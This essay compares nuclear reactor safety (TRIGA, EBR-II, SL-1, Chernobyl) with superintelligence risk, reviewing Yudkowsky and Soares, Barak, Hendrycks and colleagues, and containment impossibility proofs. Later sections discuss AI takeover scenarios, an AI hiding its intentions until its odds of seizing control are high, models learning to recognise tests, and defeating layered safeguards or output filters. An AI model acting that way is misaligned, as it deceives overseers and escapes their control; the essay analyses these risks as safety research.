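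Operators of TRIGA reactors, which universities and laboratories use for research, deliberately take them past prompt critical. According to a training page from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a reactivity of 0.012 without delayed neutrons would increase the power more than sevenfold in a hundredth of a second and nearly 500-million-fold in a tenth of a second. Operators should avoid uncontrolled power surges of this kind, according to the same page, but specially designed fuel allows TRIGA operators to start such surges deliberately.

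TRIGA fuel combines uranium with zirconium hydride, and the hydrogen in the hydride does much of the moderating. When fission heats the uranium, the hydrogen heats up with it and becomes worse at slowing neutrons, so k falls with almost no delay. Suppose the operators add a reactivity of 0.012 and β is 0.007. Reactivity then exceeds β by 0.005, so prompt neutrons alone can make the power grow. The power peaks once heating has removed that 0.005, but the fuel keeps getting hotter while the power falls, and by the end of the pulse heating has removed about 0.010. Heating ends the pulse faster than the operators could, but the remaining reactivity of about 0.002 would still sustain some power, so they drop the rods to shut the reactor down completely.

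Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), in Idaho, generated about 20 megawatts of electricity. On 3 April 1986, its operators ran two experiments from full power without a scram. In one, they turned off the pumps that drove liquid sodium through the core, and in the other, they stopped the flow that normally carried heat to the steam generator. Planchon, Golden and colleagues (1987), in *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*, report that the reactor shut down both times without damage, mainly because its parts expanded as they got hotter.

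After a loss of heat removal, the sodium entering the core gets hotter. Each extra degree Fahrenheit expands the structure and removes reactivity equal to 0.004 of β. Shutting the reactor down requires removing 0.30 of β, because the core gains that much reactivity as the power falls from full to zero. A rise of 75°F, or about 42°C, should therefore be enough, and the power did reach zero at about that point.

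This was still a heavily engineered event. For the loss-of-flow tests, the team bypassed the usual automatic scrams but installed a special one that would have acted if the core had overheated, according to Planchon and colleagues. Idaho National Laboratory's history, which says that the operators took the shutdown systems out of service, is therefore only partly right. The team also disconnected the motors that move the control rods, because a rod that withdrew by accident could easily have overpowered the feedback.

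How quickly the pumps stopped also mattered a great deal. The team modified the controls so that the pumps slowed down gradually, over about 95 seconds in some tests and 300 in others. Before the tests, they calculated the highest temperature the fuel's metal casing might reach, allowing for uncertainty: 672°C for a full-power test with the 300-second stop and 802°C for one with the 95-second stop, although the latter also had a battery-powered auxiliary pump. The normal limit was 715°C, so they first had to show that the fuel could survive higher temperatures for a short time. If both main pumps had stopped abruptly at high power, the reactor would have needed the scram.

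### What "inherent" means to engineers

Nuclear engineers use "inherent" for safety that comes from design choices, although the title *Inherent Safety Demonstration* sounds like a claim that the safety was in the reactor already. The IAEA's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) reserves the term "inherent safety characteristic" for cases where designers have eliminated a particular hazard through their choice of materials and basic design. For example, a plant designed to contain nothing combustible is inherently safe against fire, because fire cannot break out there whatever else goes wrong.

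The agency treats "intrinsic" as a synonym of "inherent", so both words cover features that designers chose. People who argue about whether a reactor's safety is inherent or engineered may therefore be describing the same part of the reactor. The delay of some fission neutrons is intrinsic in a stronger sense, because nobody chose it.

The definition also requires that an inherent safety characteristic be unable to fail, so making a hazard unlikely isn't enough. The IAEA thinks no reactor large enough for practical power production could eliminate every hazard, since the fuel always contains radioactive products that keep giving off heat. It advises against calling a whole plant inherently safe. EBR-II wouldn't count as inherently safe against a runaway, because a control rod could have overcome the reactor's feedback.

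Designers have to add components to deal with any hazard that remains, and the IAEA classifies these as passive or active. A component is passive if it needs no external input to operate, and active otherwise. A thick wall is passive, and so is a cooling system in which water circulates without a pump because warm water rises and cold water sinks. A pump that runs on outside electricity is active. Some systems combine the two, such as rods that fall under gravity after a battery-powered circuit releases them, and the IAEA counts these as the lowest grade of passive.

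A passive cooling system can still fail if a pipe breaks or someone deliberately blocks it. Active systems often allow more precise control, which may be valuable during an accident. Passive systems have an advantage when people are slow to respond. The IAEA uses the term "grace period" for how long a plant stays safe after an accident without human intervention. A three-day grace period gives staff three days to work out what has happened.

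EBR-II's shutdown was passive in this sense. *Demonstration of passive safety features in EBR-II* credits the shutdown primarily to the reactor's metal fuel. Metal conducts heat well, so the fuel runs at a lower temperature and regains less reactivity when the power drops. Planchon and colleagues say that a core with uranium oxide fuel tends to respond much less favourably. Thermal expansion shut the reactor down without anyone intervening, but it could do so because engineers had built the reactor with metal fuel and pumps that stopped slowly.

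A defender of premise 1 can therefore claim EBR-II and TRIGA as examples of engineered constraints, provided that "engineered" includes the choice of a material. This reading makes the premise much weaker, because it no longer implies that people must hold a dangerous system back by outside force, only that they must choose one whose own behaviour is favourable. Oklo is still an exception, since nobody chose anything there.

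### When the design makes things worse

SL-1 was a prototype of a small reactor that the U.S. Army wanted for remote bases. On 3 January 1961, a crew of three was reassembling the machinery that moved its control rods. The central rod had a history of sticking. According to Idaho National Laboratory, investigators concluded that one of the men pulled it out by hand to reconnect it to its drive. The explosion that followed killed all three.

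The *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation, May 1961 Thru July 1962* records that the control rod had jammed about 20 inches (51 cm) out. Atomic Insights' *What Caused the SL-1 Accident?*, a blog post whose editor calls its story conjecture, puts the critical point at about 41 cm and the prompt-critical point at about 51 cm. If so, about 10 cm of movement separated normal operation from disaster. Another Atomic Insights post, *Accident Consequences*, says that the power reached nearly 20,000 megawatts, more than 6,000 times the reactor's rated level, in a pulse lasting about four thousandths of a second.

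Steam bubbles helped to end that pulse, so SL-1 limited its own reaction, as a TRIGA reactor does. But a process that always stops by itself can still do damage before it stops. A TRIGA's fuel can absorb the heat of a pulse, whereas at SL-1 steam pressure and the water it drove upwards wrecked the vessel.

The rod at SL-1 also shows that a strong input can be dangerous. Pulling that single rod could take the reactor from fully shut down to prompt critical, and a man could pull it faster than anyone could respond. Two of the design lessons in What is Nuclear's *The SL-1 disaster* limit what operators can do: starting a reactor should require more than one rod, and the machinery should limit how fast a rod can come out.

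The trouble at Chernobyl began with the cooling water. Unit 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet reactor type that uses graphite as its moderator and ordinary water as its coolant. At Oklo, the reaction slowed when the water boiled away, because the water was the moderator. In an RBMK, the graphite keeps slowing neutrons after the water turns to steam, but the water is no longer there to absorb them, so k can rise. More power then makes more steam, which makes more power. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, where "void" means a steam bubble.

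The coefficient depended on how people loaded and ran the reactor. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which reprints two Soviet investigations, says that losing all the coolant would have lowered the reactivity by 2β in a fresh core but raised it by 4β to 5β in a core that had reached its normal mix of new and used fuel. That increase is several times what it takes to go from critical to prompt critical. According to the design documents, the coefficient would be negative in both cases. As operators removed extra absorbers from the core of Chernobyl's Unit 1, the measured effect rose from −0.16β with 215 in place to +4.9β with 39. One of the Soviet investigations attributes the high values to a wish to get more energy from each load of fuel.

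In the early hours of 26 April 1986, the operators of Unit 4 were testing whether a slowing turbine could still power the cooling pumps. They ran the test at 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700, with almost all the control rods withdrawn. As the pumps slowed, steam built up in the core. The European Nuclear Society's *neutron kinetics* says that the steam content jumped from a few percent to about 50 percent, and that each percentage point added about 0.0003 to the reactivity. A rise of 45 points would add 0.0135, about twice β. As the fuel heated up, it lowered k, as in a TRIGA reactor, but not enough to stop the surge.

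Somebody pressed the emergency shutdown button at 01:23:40. Each rod had a length of graphite attached below its absorbing section, and when the rod was fully withdrawn, there was 1.25 metres of water beneath the graphite. As the rod started down, graphite replaced this water. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the shutdown first raised k at the bottom of the core. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in, but alarms for excessive power went off three seconds after the button was pressed.

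It isn't certain that the rods destroyed the reactor. The agency's advisory group on nuclear safety, which wrote the main report, calls their effect "probably a decisive contributory factor" but says a pump failure or a broken fuel channel could have started a very similar accident. Soviet researchers simulated the shutdown with three computer models. Power rose to between 3.5 and 80 times its initial value in all three, but none reproduced a runaway within three seconds.

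The operators also lacked important information. The operating reactivity margin, roughly the number of control rods' worth of absorption left in the core, was supposed to be at least 15, but calculations after the accident put it at 6 to 8. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes each time. The operators thought the margin was for keeping the power evenly distributed. They didn't know that the void coefficient grew as the margin shrank. According to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, they also didn't know that a scram could add reactivity.

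In 1986, the advisory group accepted a Soviet account that blamed the operators almost entirely. In its later report, the group put more weight on the design but still criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot. SL-1 and Chernobyl support premise 1 insofar as both reactors lacked constraints that engineers could have provided. But some of the danger at Chernobyl was engineered. Its designers put graphite below the rods and allowed operators to remove the absorbers that had kept the void coefficient down.

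### Correcting the reactors that were left

After Unit 4 exploded, engineers altered other RBMK reactors that were still running. Afanasieva, Burlakov and colleagues (1993), in *Nuclear Technology*, describe the installation of 80 fixed absorbers in the core to reduce the void coefficient. The IAEA gives a fuller list of the changes.

| | At the time of the accident | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
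| Effect of steam on reactivity | up to 4β–5β for total loss of coolant | reduced to about β |
| Operating reactivity margin | minimum of 15 rods; 6–8 in Unit 4 | 43–48 rods |
| Time to insert the ordinary rods | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Separate fast shutdown system | none | 24 rods that remove more than 2β in under 2.5 seconds |

Engineers also replaced the old rods with a type that leaves no column of water at the bottom, so that a scram no longer begins by adding reactivity. Plants switched to fuel with 2.4 percent uranium-235, which made up for the neutrons lost to the new absorbers. The control room got a display of the reactivity margin, and bypassing the emergency protection now required two keys. New operating rules set a minimum thermal power of 700 megawatts for steady operation.

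The absorbers made a surge smaller and slower, which gave the operators more time to respond, and the fast rods let them respond sooner and more strongly. The void coefficient was still positive, so the hazard remained and the reactors were still some way from what the IAEA would call inherently safe. The advisory group added that the steam effect would grow again if plants used the richer fuel to keep each load in the core longer.

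The evidence that the changes worked varies in quality. Full-scale trials of the fast rods at the Leningrad and Ignalina plants in 1987 and 1988 confirmed how quickly the rods acted. The advisory group says only that it "has been told" of many of the other changes. The three computer models predicted that the altered reactors would shut down quickly from the conditions of the accident, but the same models had failed to reproduce the accident.

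Even so, this is a clear case in which people corrected a dangerous system after building it. They could shut the reactors down for as long as the work took, and by then they knew what was wrong. At Unit 4, they would have had to finish before 01:23:40, about three years after staff at Ignalina discovered in 1983 that inserting the rods could add reactivity. The chief design engineer had told the other plants and promised design changes, but he made none, apparently because many people believed that the conditions in which the fault mattered would never occur.

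## How far the reactor comparison carries over to a superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares use the reactor as a warning because it must run close to disaster to be useful. In their online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they write that only the 0.65 percent margin between critical and prompt critical separates useful power from an explosion too fast for any operator to stop.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use the pile to distinguish being safe from looking safe. General Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, wanted the experiment held outside the city, but construction of the building there fell behind. Arthur Compton, the physicist who hosted it, avoided asking the university's president for permission because the president would have had to refuse. James Conant, a senior science administrator, reportedly turned white when he learned the details. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the good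 outcome to Fermi's understanding of the pile, and add that nobody can model an AI even a fraction as well.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) draw a more hopeful lesson from the same industry. They write that control rods and emergency cooling prevent meltdowns, and that better safeguards might have prevented Chernobyl. They propose several layers of protection for AI. Developers would shape a system's values, limit its hacking ability, cut it off from outside networks, and have people and other AIs monitor it. No layer has to be perfect, because another layer may stop the failures it misses.

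If each of three safety layers fails one time in ten, and they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But if one attempt in twenty exploits a weakness that all the layers share, the combined failure rate is about one in twenty, which is fifty times higher. Even at one-in-a-thousand odds, a system that makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Reactor parts such as cooling pumps and control rods fail by accident, whereas a superintelligence could keep trying until all the layers failed together.

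Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that layers of safeguards would reliably hold a superintelligence. They worry most about AIs that carry out AI research without people. Their example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. They think that people who started such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it, and that there might be only one chance to get it right. So they share much of Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism about the hardest case, but they expect safeguards to do more good before it arrives.

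### Known equations and the freedom to design

Fermi's equations let him predict how the pile would behave at a value of k he had not yet tried. AI developers have nothing comparable. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, developers train a network on enormous amounts of text and examine it months later to find out what it can do. They can look up every number inside the network, but they can't calculate from those numbers how it will act in an unfamiliar situation.

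Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares overstate how much it matters that nobody fully understands AI models. In *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he points out that nobody fully understands Microsoft Windows either. It has tens of millions of lines of code, and people still discover security holes in it, but they can use and change it. He also thinks developers have more control over their models than parents have over their children, who may become artists when their parents wanted them to be doctors.

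This is good evidence that developers can build useful products without a full theory of how those products work. It is weaker evidence about situations the developers can't test, where they would need something like Fermi's equations. The security holes in Windows show how much programmers can miss even in code they wrote entirely themselves.

Reactor designers have more freedom than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest when they concede that AI designers have choices the physics of a reactor doesn't allow. The designers of TRIGA chose a fuel that lets operators safely go past prompt critical, and AI designers might find similarly forgiving designs.

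To design a superintelligence that stays safe when something goes wrong, AI developers would have to know which choices give it that property. The TRIGA reactor's designers knew how zirconium hydride behaves when it gets hot. AI developers can train a network in countless ways, but this freedom helps less while they can't predict which ways will produce a system that stays safe once it is much more capable.

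Unlike a reactor, an AI might supply some of the missing knowledge itself. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this to help much. They argue that an AI would already have to be very capable and very well aligned to solve the problem, and that people have no good way to check its solutions. Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that current safeguards are reliable enough, but they think AIs will have to help improve them, because people alone couldn't keep up with a rapidly changing population of AIs doing research.

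### A process that may plan

Yudkowsky and Soares's longest list of differences compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons, though most of it applies to reactors too. A nuclear weapon makes no plans, so a country that builds one doesn't have to worry that it will decide it doesn't want an owner. It doesn't improve or copy itself. Someone who builds one weapon in a laboratory can't deploy 100,000 more a week later, as a company could with an AI.

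A superintelligence's ability to plan strengthens the pessimistic conclusion most, because it can undermine tests as well as containment. Uranium behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a commentary on the debate about the book, says that the most advanced AIs are probably aware when people are testing them. It distinguishes this direct argument about AI from the reactor comparison, which it calls "meta-level". The reactor proves that a hazard with a narrow margin and a fast runaway can exist, but only evidence about AI can show whether AI is such a hazard.

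An AI's ability to plan can also help people. An AI that shared its operators' aims could notice a problem, report it and shut itself down, and it could follow an instruction to stop, which a reactor can't do. Planning makes an AI harder to contain than a reactor only if the AI's plans conflict with its operators' plans.

In a reactor that goes past prompt critical, the growth of the reaction is itself the accident, whereas an AI's capability grows during development, which may take months, even if the finished system can then act faster than people can follow. Barak considers a case in which each AI trains its successor in half the time its own training took. If the first round takes eight months, the next takes four, then two, and the whole endless series would take 16 months. That is very fast for governments and regulators, but much slower than a reactor, which can run away in a split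 second. People would have much more time to respond during development than after the system had started to act against them.

### A threshold nobody can calculate

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone standing beside a pile of uranium bricks whose physics no one understands. Scientists disagree about how many bricks would make it explode, and this person takes their disagreement as a reason to keep adding bricks. An opponent answers that if experts think an explosion is possible but can't work out where it begins, people should stop adding them. The opponent also isn't reassured by the argument that every growing process reaches a limit, because a bullet's speed has a limit and it still goes through skin.

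In a real pile, physicists can estimate where the threshold is without crossing it. When k is below 1, a single neutron leads to 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, counting itself. The total is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. Its reciprocal, 1 − k, falls steadily to zero as k approaches 1. By measuring the reciprocal as the pile gets bigger, physicists can predict roughly when it will reach zero.

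Nobody has found a quantity that falls to zero as an AI approaches the ability to overpower people. Researchers can measure how well a system writes code or answers exam questions, but they have no agreed formula for turning those scores into an estimate of how close it is to that ability. The lack of such a measure strengthens the case for caution, because a developer can't deliberately stay at a tenth of the distance to the threshold, as Fermi did.

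Barak doubts that there is a single threshold to look for. An AI might become dangerous in cybersecurity long before it becomes dangerous in biology, or vice versa. He also asks what would count as taking over. Controlling the United States presumably would, but he thinks controlling North Korea, or one company whose power keeps growing, might too. If the dangers arrive one at a time, people may notice the first in time to respond.

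The book compares AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Every rung but the top one multiplies a company's money by five, and the top one explodes and kills everyone. Barak replies that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest the world is like this. He also objects that the book describes reactor accidents without mentioning all the reactors that worked, though he grants that the omission would make sense if crossing one threshold really ended everything.

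### When the experts are wrong

Equations don't guarantee a correct prediction. In the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test, lithium-7 made the explosion about three times as powerful as forecast. An earlier hydrogen device had worked in the Ivy Mike test, but it did not rely on lithium, so the designers could not have learned from it how lithium-7 would behave.

This counts against the view that understanding alone made Chicago Pile-1 safe, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Fermi could have been wrong too. They don't condemn him for taking the risk, because the worst plausible result was an exclusion zone around Chicago and nobody in 1942 knew that Nazi Germany would fail to get close to a bomb.

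Fermi also had some margin for error. If he had been wrong about the pile's reactivity by the same factor of three, k would have been about 1.0018, still well short of prompt critical. The formula with a single average delay then gives a doubling time of 23 seconds instead of 85, and he would still have had time to put the control rod back. A large enough margin can make up for an error in the theory, which is an argument for the kind of safeguards Hendrycks and colleagues want. Fermi's margin wouldn't have protected him from the unknown effect that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, which pushes k to 1.02, about three times as far above 1 as prompt critical.

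Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared it might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Compton told Robert Oppenheimer that the highest acceptable risk was three in a million. Calculations suggested that the real risk was lower, so the test went ahead. If those calculations had missed something as important as lithium-7 and the atmosphere had ignited, nobody would have been left to correct them.

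### One attempt or many

Engineers could fix the other RBMK reactors after Chernobyl because the accident left those reactors, and most of the world, intact. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people won't get a second attempt at superintelligence. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another page of the supplement, distinguishes the time before an AI could kill everyone or resist correction from the time after. Researchers can test their methods safely only in the earlier period, but the methods have to work in the later one.

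Their example is a person who wants to make his co-worker Bob dictator of the country and first tries him out as mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching him and can still beat him up, so the trial is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

Researchers might try to test how an AI would behave with real power by convincing it that it already has an army. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to fall for this isn't the one that matters. A good theory of how AIs think might tell researchers which laboratory conditions would produce the same state of mind as real power, but nobody could test the theory beforehand on an AI that had such power. Yudkowsky and Soares raise the same objection to letting several superintelligences police one another, because people would have to get that scheme right the first time too.

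They compare the problem to sending cargo to another star at close to the speed of light using Newton's mechanics. Newton's theory had passed a huge number of tests, and the main hints that it would fail were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. They grant that engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt with robust tools and a strong theory, but they think AI researchers have neither.

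Barak expects people to have many attempts. He says there will be a series of Bobs, each more capable than the last. An early one does an intern's work, a later one manages a team, and eventually one might run a real town and another a province. For the disaster to come without warning, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly, although AIs aren't perfect at anything else. Barak thinks that bad tendencies would show up first in smaller failures, and that people would be using AI to strengthen their own defences in the meantime. He isn't confident that they would respond well, and writes that humanity might fail at every attempt.

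In *More Was Possible*, her review of the book, Clara Collier complains that many of its premises are not fully explained. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she withdraws some of her more extreme wording about sudden takeoff, but still maintains that the book's scenario makes sense only if a radical discontinuity separates the first AGI from earlier systems.

In a chain reaction, a gradual change can produce a sharp difference. When k rises smoothly from 0.999 to 1.001, a reaction that would have died out grows instead. Several replies to Barak make a similar point about AI, that however smoothly capability rises, at some stage a failure would kill the people who were supposed to learn from it.

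One writer replies with a numerical example. Suppose an AI's chance of taking over successfully rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try only when it thinks the chance has reached 23 percent. It behaves well for 22 days, and its developers can't infer from its good behaviour on day 22 what it will do on day 23. If they can trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, it will try on day 18, when it has an 82 percent chance of failing. They can then study a real attempt. But they still need a remedy that works when the AI's chances are higher, and the writer doesn't know what that would be.

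Barak objects that this AI cares only about taking over, so it has no reason to misbehave in smaller ways beforehand. He also expects there to be many AIs from different companies, some of which would give themselves away. If 100 independent systems each had a 1 percent chance of giving itself away, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one did. However, copies of the same model aren't independent, and whatever keeps one patient will probably keep the others patient too.

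Catching an AI misbehaving doesn't guarantee that developers will fix the underlying problem. According to another reply to Barak, they will train models not to misbehave in the ways they have observed, while the models get better at recognising tests. The measured rate of misbehaviour would then fall to zero, which would look like progress even if the underlying problem remained. Even after succeeding with one superintelligence, people would face the same risk with the next. If each of ten generations had an independent 5 percent chance of a fatal failure, humanity's chance of surviving all ten would be about 60 percent.

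Barak accepts that if AIs ran much of the world's infrastructure and all turned malicious at once, they could cause human extinction. He therefore agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that there could be a failure nobody survives to study, but he disagrees with them about how much people can learn from earlier failures. One commenter on his side notes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, since a new setting may be similar in every way that matters. But a setting in which an AI could win differs in one way that matters, because it would give an AI with hostile aims a new reason to act on them. Evidence from weaker systems could still show how reliably training produces good aims.

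How much people can learn between failures also depends on how fast capability grows. Barak relies on a measure by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that models can complete half the time. Barak thought this length of time was quadrupling every year, so he expected noticeable gaps between AIs that match a top hacker, a top hacking team and a top national agency.

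More recent estimates show faster growth. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, found that task length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold growth a year. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, or about sevenfold growth a year. Steady growth at either rate fits Barak's view that progress is continuous, but it would shorten the gaps he is counting on.

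The trend might also be a poor guide to what comes next. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a new kind of AI could go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent after perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, without anyone deploying it along the way. Its author admits this belief is unusual. AI 2027, a forecast that Barak discusses with his critics, assumes millions of person-years for the same step. Barak thinks that if superintelligence requires an entirely different approach, it is probably further away and today's systems are less risky. One critic replies that the current approach and a different one could both lead to superintelligence.

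Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that if AI greatly accelerates progress, there will by default be no time for slow trial and error. That process can take years, as it did with the RBMK reactors, whose designers had still not fixed the control-rod fault when the Chernobyl accident happened about three years after its discovery. In three years, the tasks AIs can complete would become 64 times longer at the rate Barak assumed, and about 5,000 times longer at the rate METR measured. A company that took that long to act on a warning would be applying the lesson to a far more capable system than the one that prompted it.

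## What the impossibility proofs show about containment

Developers would depend less on learning from failures if they could prove a superintelligence safe before letting it act in the world. Alfonseca and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that no program could do this check in general. Their proof is valid, but it doesn't apply to many kinds of containment.

### The halting problem

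Some programs finish, such as one that adds two numbers, and others run for ever, such as one that counts upwards from 1 with no instruction to stop. It can be hard to tell which kind a program is. Suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture there is no such number, but nobody has proved this, so nobody knows whether the program will stop. Running it settles the question only if it stops, because a program that is still going after a year might stop later or might never stop.

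In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. The program would loop for ever if the procedure predicted that it would finish, and finish if the procedure predicted that it would loop for ever. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the procedure cannot exist.

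### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would also be a perfect test for halting. Suppose a procedure could take any program and input and correctly say whether running them would harm people. Now take any computation and build a new program with two steps:

1. Run the computation.
2. Harm people.

The first step harms nobody, because the computation has no connection to the outside world. The program reaches the second step only if the computation finishes. Anyone who could tell whether this program was harmful without running it would know whether the computation finishes. If the first step were a search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, they would have settled a problem that mathematicians have worked on since 1742. The trick works for every computation, so a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem. No such test exists,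 because the halting problem is unsolvable.

So no procedure can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. This doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is harmless. The paper illustrates the difficulty with busy beavers, which write the most symbols of any program of their size that eventually stops. No general procedure can identify them at every size. When the paper appeared in 2021, the question had not been settled even for machines with only five internal states. The best candidate known ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other machines seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed a computer-checked proof that settled every five-state machine. But the difficulty rises steeply with size, and the record six-state machine that the paper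 mentions runs for more than 10^36,534 steps.

To apply the theorem to a superintelligence, the paper assumes that it could simulate any program, that its input could contain any program, and that it has an instruction for harming people. But a system that is able to run the two-step program may not be willing to. The paper quotes Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. Suppose someone asks a librarian to work through a computation by hand and burn down the library if it ends. She could do the arithmetic, but her colleagues can predict that she won't burn down the library without having to solve the halting problem. Their prediction isn't a proof, though, and nobody yet knows how to judge a superintelligence's character as well as her colleagues can judge hers.

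The paper's definition of containment is also strict. A machine is containable only if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A prison guard who never unlocks a cell would fail by this definition because he holds harmless prisoners as well as dangerous ones.

A physical barrier can work without anyone predicting what the system will do, and the proof doesn't show that such a barrier would break. The proof itself relies on one, since its first step is harmless only because the computation is isolated. The 2021 paper begins with the assumption that people have a perfect box in which to test a superintelligence. Its question is whether they could then be sure the system was safe to let out. The theorem therefore concerns the decision to release the system. It doesn't address whether a real box would hold, which depends on locks, wires and the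 people nearby. The paper's objection to total isolation is that it would throw away the benefits of building the system.

The claim also became narrower between versions of the paper. The 2016 version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* calls containment impossible in principle, whereas the 2021 version says this only of "total containment" and adds that approximate methods might bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero. A low average error rate is only partly reassuring, because a superintelligence could search for the programs that such a method misjudges. A method that sometimes rejected safe programs but never approved harmful ones would be safer.

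### A checker that refuses what it cannot prove

Suppose some programs control a valve, and opening it beyond 80 percent floods a room. Each program uses a formula to calculate the valve's setting from a number x between 0 and 10. A checker examines the formula without running the program. It works out the lowest and highest values each part of the formula could take, combines them as if the parts varied independently, and approves the program only if the highest resulting setting is 80 percent or less.

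| Formula for the setting | Range the checker calculates | Real range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x + 20 | 20 to 70 | 20 to 70 | approved |
| 10x | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 | refused |
| 3x(10 − x) | 0 to 300 | 0 to 75 | refused |
| 3x(10 − x), capped at 80 | 0 to 80 | 0 to 75 | approved |

The checker never approves a program that could flood the room. It also rejects 3x(10 − x), which is harmless, because it does not rule out x and 10 − x both being 10 at once. The capped version produces the same settings for every x, but the checker can prove it safe. Whether a proof is available can therefore depend on how a program is written, even when its behaviour is the same.

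This checker can handle the two-step program from the proof. It refuses the program if the second step sets the valve to 100, whatever the first step is. The room therefore stays dry, although the checker refuses a harmless program if the first step would have run forever.

Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a checker of this kind will turn away infinitely many harmless programs, provided that the programs it examines can run without limit. If it turned away only finitely many, programmers could add them to a list of exceptions and have a perfect checker, which the theorem rules out. But the theorem leaves open whether anybody needs the programs that the checker refuses.

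Alfonseca and colleagues point out that formal verification by mathematical proof works only for restricted classes of program, and has served in areas such as train scheduling. They think that in practice people would need programs outside those classes. A superintelligence that helped with epidemics or poverty, for example, would take the state of the whole world as its input. This is a more serious objection to containment than the theorem, because nobody can write a rule for "harm" as simple as a numerical threshold such as "above 80 percent". But it is a judgement about existing techniques, and better ones might weaken it.

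### Limits on running time

Undecidability arises only because programs can run without limit. If a program must stop after a million steps, a checker can simulate those steps and see what happens. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building such limits into AI. An ordinary neural network already performs a fixed amount of calculation on each input, so it always finishes. A language model could in principle produce text forever, so developers cap the length of its output. If someone runs the model in a loop, as people do to make an AI agent, the loop also needs a cap to guarantee that it finishes.

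Checking a finite number of cases can still take far too long. An input of 64 bits, enough for about eight characters of text, has 2^64 possible values, and a computer that tested a billion of them a second would need 585 years. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of chess, which has about 10^44 positions, far too many for any computer to go through. It argues from such cases that a checker for highly expressive systems can't be sound (everything it approves is safe), complete (it approves everything safe) and fast all at once. The valve checker is sound and fast but not complete.

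A limit on running time doesn't limit the consequences either. A program can send an email in a thousandth of a second and stop, but the people who read it can act on it for years. Checking for that kind of harm would require simulating the readers as well.

### Proofs for systems designed to be provable

The theorem applies equally to a program that is already running and to one that nobody has written yet. But designers have an advantage because they can choose which program to write, such as the capped formula instead of the uncapped one. Melo and colleagues recommend that developers start from a few components proven to have a property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Developers could build infinitely many systems this way, each with its own guarantee. The paper concludes that alignment should come from the architecture, because imposing it afterwards on an arbitrary model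 may require a proof that does not exist.

This supports a limited version of premise 1. Proofs are available for systems that people design to be provable, but much less often for systems that already exist. However, people can control something without a proof, as Fermi did with the first reactor.

Melo and colleagues also describe a method that counts against their own advice, because engineers could apply it to a finished system. A separate program, the judge, checks every output of a model, and a filter replaces any output the judge rejects with one already known to be acceptable. This works for any model that always finishes running, including one whose inner workings nobody understands. The 80 percent cap is a small filter of this kind, and an engineer could add it to an old valve program in an afternoon.

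To filter a superintelligence's outputs, somebody would have to write a judge that recognises every unacceptable one, which Melo and colleagues call the main practical difficulty. The system would also have to be unable to remove or deceive the filter. Whether people could add a filter later depends on Premise 3, that the system could prevent them from imposing new constraints, and the halting problem doesn't establish whether that premise is true.

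Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that guarantees may not last if a system can rewrite itself. He proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no procedure can decide for every system whether its next change will preserve its safety status. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

The conclusion is broader than the theorem, which assumes a rule of self-modification that turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. A valve program that rewrites its formula every night but always keeps the 80 percent cap, for example, may go on changing its behaviour for ever without flooding the room. Gumbau Mezquita would probably count the cap as a loss of generality, since he describes containment methods as trading away generality, speed or exactness. He may be right that such restrictions would make a superintelligence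 less capable, but the theorem doesn't show how much less. He also says his result doesn't imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

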